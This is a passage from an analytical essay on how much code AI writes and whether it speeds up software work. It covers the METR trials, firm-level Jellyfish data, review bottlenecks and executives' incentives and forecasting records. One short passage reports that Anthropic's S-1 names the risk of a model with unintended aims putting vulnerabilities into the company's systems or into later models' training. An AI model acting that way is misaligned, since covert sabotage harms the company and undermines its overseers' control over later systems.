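| Developers | Change in time when they could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include zero, so neither result clearly shows that AI saved time. METR nevertheless thought that developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made it look less useful in the trial than it was.

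Some developers refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which a coin flip had ruled out AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save one hour on each of five tasks and eight hours on each of the other five. Across all ten, AI would cut the time from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If she submits only the five tasks on which AI saves one hour, the measured saving in the trial would be 10%.

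METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that its data were "only very weak evidence" for how much the gain had grown, and began redesigning the study.

Developers turned down money to avoid working without AI, which is some evidence that they find it useful. But they could prefer working with AI even if it doesn't make them faster, since people in the first trial were slower with AI and believed they were faster.

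### From share to speed

The earlier formula for comparative advantage implies that people may not get their work done much faster even if AI writes all the code. If writing code took 40% of their working week and now takes none, they do the same work 1.67 times as fast.

Time spent instructing the AI or checking its work reduces that gain. The next table is for a project that used to take 100 hours, 40 of them for writing code. In every row, AI writes all of the code.

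| Hours spent instructing and checking AI | Total hours | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1.67 times |
| 10 | 70 | 1.43 times |
| 22 | 82 | 1.22 times |
| 40 | 100 | No change |
| 59 | 119 | 0.84 times |

The third row has the same 18% saving as the returning developers in METR's second trial, and the last row has the same 19% slowdown as the first trial. METR did not measure AI's share of the code in this way, but the table shows that a 100% share is compatible with either result.

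*Who is using AI to code?* found that AI was writing 29% of Python functions in the US, and estimates that this raised programmers' output, measured by their contributions on GitHub, by only 3.6%. If the number of functions grew at the same rate as contributions, programmers now produced about 104 functions for every 100 they used to write, and AI wrote 30 of those. AI had mostly replaced code that people would otherwise have written themselves.

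The estimate comes from comparing the same programmers when they used AI more and when they used it less, not from an experiment. Daniotti and colleagues thought that errors in measuring AI use had probably made the effect look smaller than it was. Programmers may also have spent the time they saved on other work, which would not appear on GitHub.

### Code review at 718 firms

A company can produce more code without finishing more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tested this with data from Jellyfish, whose software helps companies track their engineers' work. The data cover 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026, and include code changes, task lists, calendars and AI tool use.

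Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because legal and security approval took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had just adopted a tool with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't yet adopted one. This works if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the tool, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

| Outcome | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting AI agents |
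|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more | 30% more |
| Commits | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more | 23% more |
| Tasks and projects finished | No significant change | No significant change |

All three increases in code were statistically significant for agents, but only the increase in commits was significant for assistants, which suggest code as people work. These increases are averages for whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools, so the gain for heavy users was probably larger.

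Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks and larger projects that engineers marked as completed. For a task, this normally means that the new code is in use. The estimated effect of agents was slightly positive, but the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. To check whether firms were completing bigger tasks rather than more of them, the researchers also predicted how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that tasks had grown. The study could still have missed improvements that don't appear in a task list, such as cleaner code.

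Much of the extra code got held up in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for correction. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and its reviewers have time for 22. If agents raise the number of changes to 26, the team can finish only 22, so 30% more changes lead to 10% more finished work. If the new changes also need more correction, the reviewers will get through fewer than 22.

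Teams can avoid the review queue by skipping review. Amplifying examined 268 agent-made pull requests merged in established public projects in August 2026 or just before, and found that no second person had reviewed 56% of them. Companies with paying customers may be less willing to take that risk. Amazon, for example, responded to its outages by requiring more human approval.

The study also makes company reports of higher output harder to interpret. Chen and Stratton found a much larger increase in code than in finished software, and Meta's 30% rise in output per engineer, for example, may reflect the same pattern.

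The researchers found no significant effect on jobs. For agents, they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total employment. For engineers, they could rule out only falls of more than 13.8%, so a firm could have cut one engineering job in ten because of AI without the researchers detecting it.

The data end in March 2026, and over the next six months the number of pull requests that agents started on GitHub grew about sixfold. Since then, human reviewers may have fallen further behind, or AI reviewers, which Anthropic already uses on every change, may have taken over some of their work.

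## What the executives stood to gain and what they could see

Amodei's 90% was more than double what outsiders measured, and one explanation is that he was advertising. Many people suspected AI executives in general of this. In March 2025, the month of Amodei's forecast, Todd published an article arguing that AI had a significant chance of matching human intelligence across the board by 2030. He recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that many readers accused him of buying into chief executives' hype.

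The executives did have a lot to gain. They also had information that nobody else had, and the two need separate treatment.

### Investors and customers

On 3 March 2025, a week before Amodei spoke, Anthropic announced that it had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Anthropic linked the news to its recent launches of the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the agent Claude Code, and said it planned further progress in coding in the coming months. Its customers included Cursor, Codeium and Replit, which sell coding tools. A manager who expected AI to write 90% of code by September would have a good reason to buy such tools soon.

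Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales, extended over a year) had reached $1 billion by December 2024 and reportedly grew another 30% in the next two months, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic raises $3.5 billion, reaching $61.5 billion valuation*. At the $61.5 billion valuation, investors were paying about 47 times annualised revenue, which makes sense only if they expected much more growth.

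Amodei knew that AI's progress depended partly on people believing in it. In the Council on Foreign Relations talk, Froman asked him what could stop that progress. One of his three answers was a stock market disruption in which people stopped believing that the technology would advance. Funding would then dry up, making their belief self-fulfilling.

The timing of the March round is weaker evidence of a sales pitch than it looks. Anthropic had already closed the round when Amodei spoke, so his forecast can't have helped to raise the money. The company doesn't seem to have been short of investors either, since it raised $3.5 billion after reportedly setting out to raise only $2 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $3.5B at $61.5B valuation to advance its AI research* (2025).

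The forecast could have helped Anthropic raise its next round, $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion (Anthropic, 2025). But Anthropic announced that round on 2 September, eight days before the deadline for the 90% forecast, when AI was plainly not writing that share of the world's code. Investors still tripled the valuation, probably because sales kept growing. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts revenue in the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, fourteen times the figure for a year earlier.

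Zuckerberg had a spending increase to defend. Two weeks after his podcast with Rogan, he wrote a Facebook post about Meta's plans for the year. Nolan reported that Meta would invest $60–65 billion in 2025, up from $38–40 billion in 2024, and that the same post mentioned the AI engineer. Meta didn't expect to sell the AI engineer soon, but if shareholders asked what the extra $20 billion or more was for, Zuckerberg could say that the AI would speed up Meta's own research.

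Some of the other speakers had a financial interest in Anthropic. Amazon doubled its investment to $8 billion in late 2024, SiliconANGLE reported, and Garman's cloud division became Anthropic's main cloud provider. Salesforce's investment arm joined Anthropic's March 2025 funding round. In October 2025, Benioff still asked the question that made Amodei retreat from "absolutely true" to "not uniformly".

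### Hiring, layoffs and pressure on staff

AI also gives companies a flattering explanation for employing fewer people. Benioff credited AI for a hiring freeze that Salesforce's earlier overhiring might explain just as well. Investors would presumably rather hear about a productivity gain than about past overhiring. Meta's finance chief was more careful and gave no figure for AI's part in the company's 2026 job cuts.

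Executives are also speaking to their own staff. Garman made his forecast to employees, and Amazon later set targets for using its coding agent. When the head of a division says that most developers may soon stop coding, they have a reason to learn the new tools. The forecast can help make itself true, because AI's share of the code rises as developers adopt the tools, whether or not they get more done.

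An executive can require engineers to use AI tools only at their own company. Amodei, for example, could have told every engineer at Anthropic to use Claude Code, but not engineers at a bank.

### Reasons to warn and reasons for caution

Amodei gave a different reason for speaking as he did, saying he was trying to "spread the message to more people". He told the audience he was most disturbed by how few people realised what was coming, and that this kept him up at night. He guessed that a few million people realised it, most of them in Silicon Valley, while everyone else thought of AI as chatbots.

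The forecast fits this motive at least as well as the commercial one. He made it when asked about jobs, then went straight on to describe a future in which AI can do everything people can. That prospect is unlikely to persuade programmers to buy software, though it might persuade their managers.

Executives can be sincere and still get the date wrong. Someone who wants governments to prepare is as tempted as a salesman to name an early date, because a warning about this September gets more attention than one about 2030.

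Amodei's public and commercial aims also overlapped. Anthropic had just sent the White House proposals that included keeping export controls on advanced chips and building much more electricity supply for data centres. He defended both on national security grounds, but the controls would also hold back Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek, and Anthropic needs the electricity. The proposals don't show whether security or commercial benefit mattered more to him.

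Executives also have incentives to be cautious, including the fear of ridicule. Amodei said that if the technology stalled, people would spend the next ten years laughing at him, and he acknowledged that he might be "high on my own supply".

Another is the law, since investors in the US can sue a company over materially false statements. Listed companies get some protection for forecasts if they also explain what could go wrong, but not for forecasts made in an initial public offering. The law can also apply to what executives say on podcasts, but they usually prepare more carefully for earnings calls. This may be why Zuckerberg's forecast about the AI engineer was weaker on Meta's earnings call than on Rogan's podcast, or he may just have been responding to an analyst's more precise question.

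In one passage of its October 2026 share prospectus, the S-1, Anthropic wrote that its models produce "a large and growing share of our code", but gave no percentage (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company presented this as a risk, because a model with aims its makers didn't intend could put vulnerabilities into Anthropic's systems or into the training of later models.

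Readers disagreed about how frank the prospectus was. Nolan noted that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages dealt with risks, and thought the warnings might be the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing down the danger and trying to sound like a normal company. They may both be right, since Nolan was comparing Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz was writing for people who already knew what Anthropic usually says.

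By 2026 Anthropic had a reason to report less AI involvement in its work, because a doubling of its pace of progress would count as an early warning of danger. In its August risk report, the company said the speed-up was below that level, and it said so more firmly in public than in private. This suggests that Anthropic did not always exaggerate what its AI could do.

### What the companies could see

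An AI laboratory sees its models before its customers do. Amodei said in March 2025 that Anthropic's latest release was approaching the company's third safety level, which covers models that could help an unskilled person make, for example, a biological weapon. Anthropic knew this from its own testing, and it was presumably also working on the models that customers would be using by the summer. But Amodei added that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people have used it, which limits what a laboratory can learn from seeing it early.

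He and his future co-founders had also tracked how models improved with more computing power and data since the days when training one cost $1,000 to $10,000. In 2025 he estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, while companies' spending on training was rising about tenfold.

growth in effective resources = fall in cost × rise in spending = 4 × 10 = 40 times a year

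Over six months, that comes to a little more than sixfold. Outsiders could estimate such trends too, but the head of a lab also knows how much the lab plans to spend next.

Usage data were a third advantage. Anthropic had begun to publish summaries of what people used Claude for and whether it helped them with a task or did it for them. The company could see this in far more detail than anyone else, but only for people who already used Claude. Suppose one developer in ten is a customer, AI writes 60% of customers' code and 10% of everyone else's, and all developers write the same amount of code. The company would see 60% in its own data, but the figure for all developers would be 15%.

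Anthropic's staff used Claude Code before the company released it as a preview in February 2025. They could watch their own habits change while outsiders could judge only from older tools.

Amodei could have seen evidence in Anthropic's own code that should have made him less confident. Anthropic later reported that before the release, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of merged lines. If that means 3%, Claude wrote one line for every 32 others. At 90%, it would write nine for every one. To reach that level by 10 September, the ratio would have had to double about every three and a half weeks after the release. Going by Greenblatt's estimate that Claude wrote about half of the merged code in October, it actually doubled about every seven weeks.

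Anthropic published the low starting figure only in 2026, so Amodei may not have known it when he spoke. The wide range he gave that September suggests he still had no exact figure. He might have been able to find one within the company, but he may not have looked before going on stage.

This information is not much help in predicting adoption at other companies, where legal approval, old codebases and slow reviews can all cause delays. Anthropic's engineers needed nobody else's permission to use their own product, and they could ask the people who built it for help. Amodei was therefore well placed to predict what AI would be able to do and fairly well placed to predict how his own staff would use it, but not much better placed than anyone else to predict how other companies, such as banks, would use it.

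### "They profit from it, so discount it"

Dismissing the forecasts as marketing relies on an argument along these lines:

1. The executives profit if people believe that AI will soon write most code.
2. People who profit from a claim will make it whether or not it is true.
3. Hearing them make the claim is therefore no evidence that it is true.
4. The claim is therefore probably false.

Most of the executives stood to profit from their predictions, but missing a deadline also damages a forecaster's credibility, especially if they will soon ask the public to believe a much bigger forecast.

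Commercial interest does not fully explain what the executives said about AI coding. Krishna runs a company that sells AI coding tools, yet he predicted a low share. IBM also sells programmers' time through its consulting business, so he may have had mixed incentives, which makes it even harder to infer a forecast from a motive. Pichai could have announced about 70% in spring 2025 but chose a much lower figure, and Altman, who had as much to sell as Amodei, played down the coding agents available at the time.

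The last step fails even if everything before it is true. How far a statement should change a listener's mind depends on how much likelier the speaker is to make it when it is true than when it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

Suppose a listener starts out thinking that a forecast has a 20% chance of coming true, which is odds of one to four.

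| Chance the speaker makes the forecast if it is true | Chance if it is false | Listener's new belief |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 90% | 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 60% | 90% | 14% |

If a speaker would make the forecast whether or not it was true, hearing it should leave the listener's estimate at 20%, and she should rely on other evidence, such as tests of the models. The forecast should lower her estimate only if he is more likely to make it when it is false.

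The head of a company whose technology is failing may make grander promises than one whose technology works, because he needs to keep investors calm. But Anthropic didn't look like it was hiding a failing product. Its revenue had grown tenfold in a year, and its latest funding round had apparently raised more than the company first sought.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, discusses claims much bolder than the coding predictions, such as the imminent arrival of AI far beyond human ability. He thinks it would be wrong to dismiss them as the work of charlatans like Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos was a fraud, partly because many well-informed people take the claims seriously, including some with impressive forecasting records.

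Some people with no AI model to sell also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in spring 2025 by a small research group, described AI taking over all coding during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They later revised the figure to about 75%, and the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%. At 75%, progress they expected to take a year would take 16 months.

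People can therefore be too optimistic about AI without a profit motive, though profit may still have played a part in Amodei's case. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and people in and around the AI labs read the same research and talk to one another, so they could make the same mistake even if their motives differed.

An executive's motives give more reason to doubt his unaudited description of the present than his prediction about the future, even though the prediction sounds wilder. Anyone can compare a forecast with public trends. But nobody outside Anthropic could check what share of its code AI was writing in September 2025, so listeners had only Amodei's word for it, and he was generous to himself, as Greenblatt complained.

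### Insiders and outsiders compared

Comparing company leaders' forecasting record with other people's is one way to judge how far to discount their predictions. The research group Epoch AI examined a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The respondents were mostly junior. Of the 73% who reported some experience in AI, four fifths had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

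| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real problems in open-source Python projects) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

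They overestimated progress on only one of the four tests, SWE-bench Verified, which is the most like ordinary programming. The error was small, and Epoch AI thought it might be due to chance. They underestimated revenue by almost half, even though they were more optimistic about AI than nearly anyone.

The Cybench forecasts show how reasoning from motives can go wrong. Many forecasters thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Epoch AI suspects the median forecast was 20 points too low mainly because of this assumption and because forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend.

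In October 2026, Todd compared company leaders' predictions with those of other forecasters over 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were the main group to have been too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that when they said something would happen in six months, it took between six and 18 months.

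AI Forecast Ledger makes bold forecasts look much worse. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted four as missed, including Amodei's 90%. But the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, and five is a very small sample. It also scores each one as a hit or a miss, so a forecast that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never does. Todd asked how late the forecasts were, so Amodei's can be a miss by the site's standard and, for Anthropic's own code, slightly too optimistic by Todd's.

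The executives may have forecast well without inside information. Todd attributes his own errors to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued. Anyone could have forecast that from public data, but people at the laboratories were more willing to.

Expertise alone doesn't reliably make forecasts more accurate. In a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate on short-term questions, and neither group beat simple algorithms, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

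The next question is whether Todd's comparison says anything about code. Some of the things he scored are close to what the executives predicted:

- LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI on programming contest problems, which is what Weil was talking about. Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, and AI reached 53% a year early.
- METR's time horizon measures how long a task AI can complete, judged by how long it would take a person. On the version that requires success 80% of the time, most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, and AI got there in April. This bears on Zuckerberg's mid-level engineer, although METR's tasks are tidier than an engineer's usual work.
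- The share of work tasks that people do with AI's help is the nearest thing to Amodei's share of code. Most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%.

Even this last measure is only loosely comparable to the executives' predictions, because it covers every kind of work and counts assistance rather than authorship. It does show that adoption can differ widely from ability. AI beat the forecasts on both, but it solved more than half of a set of hard contest problems while helping with only about one work task in 18. Todd also notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

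Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who predicted AI's abilities well have a poorer record on politics, economics and culture, where extending past trends works less well. How much code AI writes at Anthropic depends largely on its abilities, since engineers there adopt new models at once, but how much it writes worldwide depends largely on economics.

Applying Todd's rule to Amodei's forecast triples his six months to 18 and moves the deadline for 90% to 10 September 2026. Anthropic had probably reached 90%, or come close, by then. For the industry as a whole, developers' estimates from that summer and GitHub's count for September were only about half as high. The later deadline was therefore roughly right for Anthropic but still far too early for the rest of the industry.
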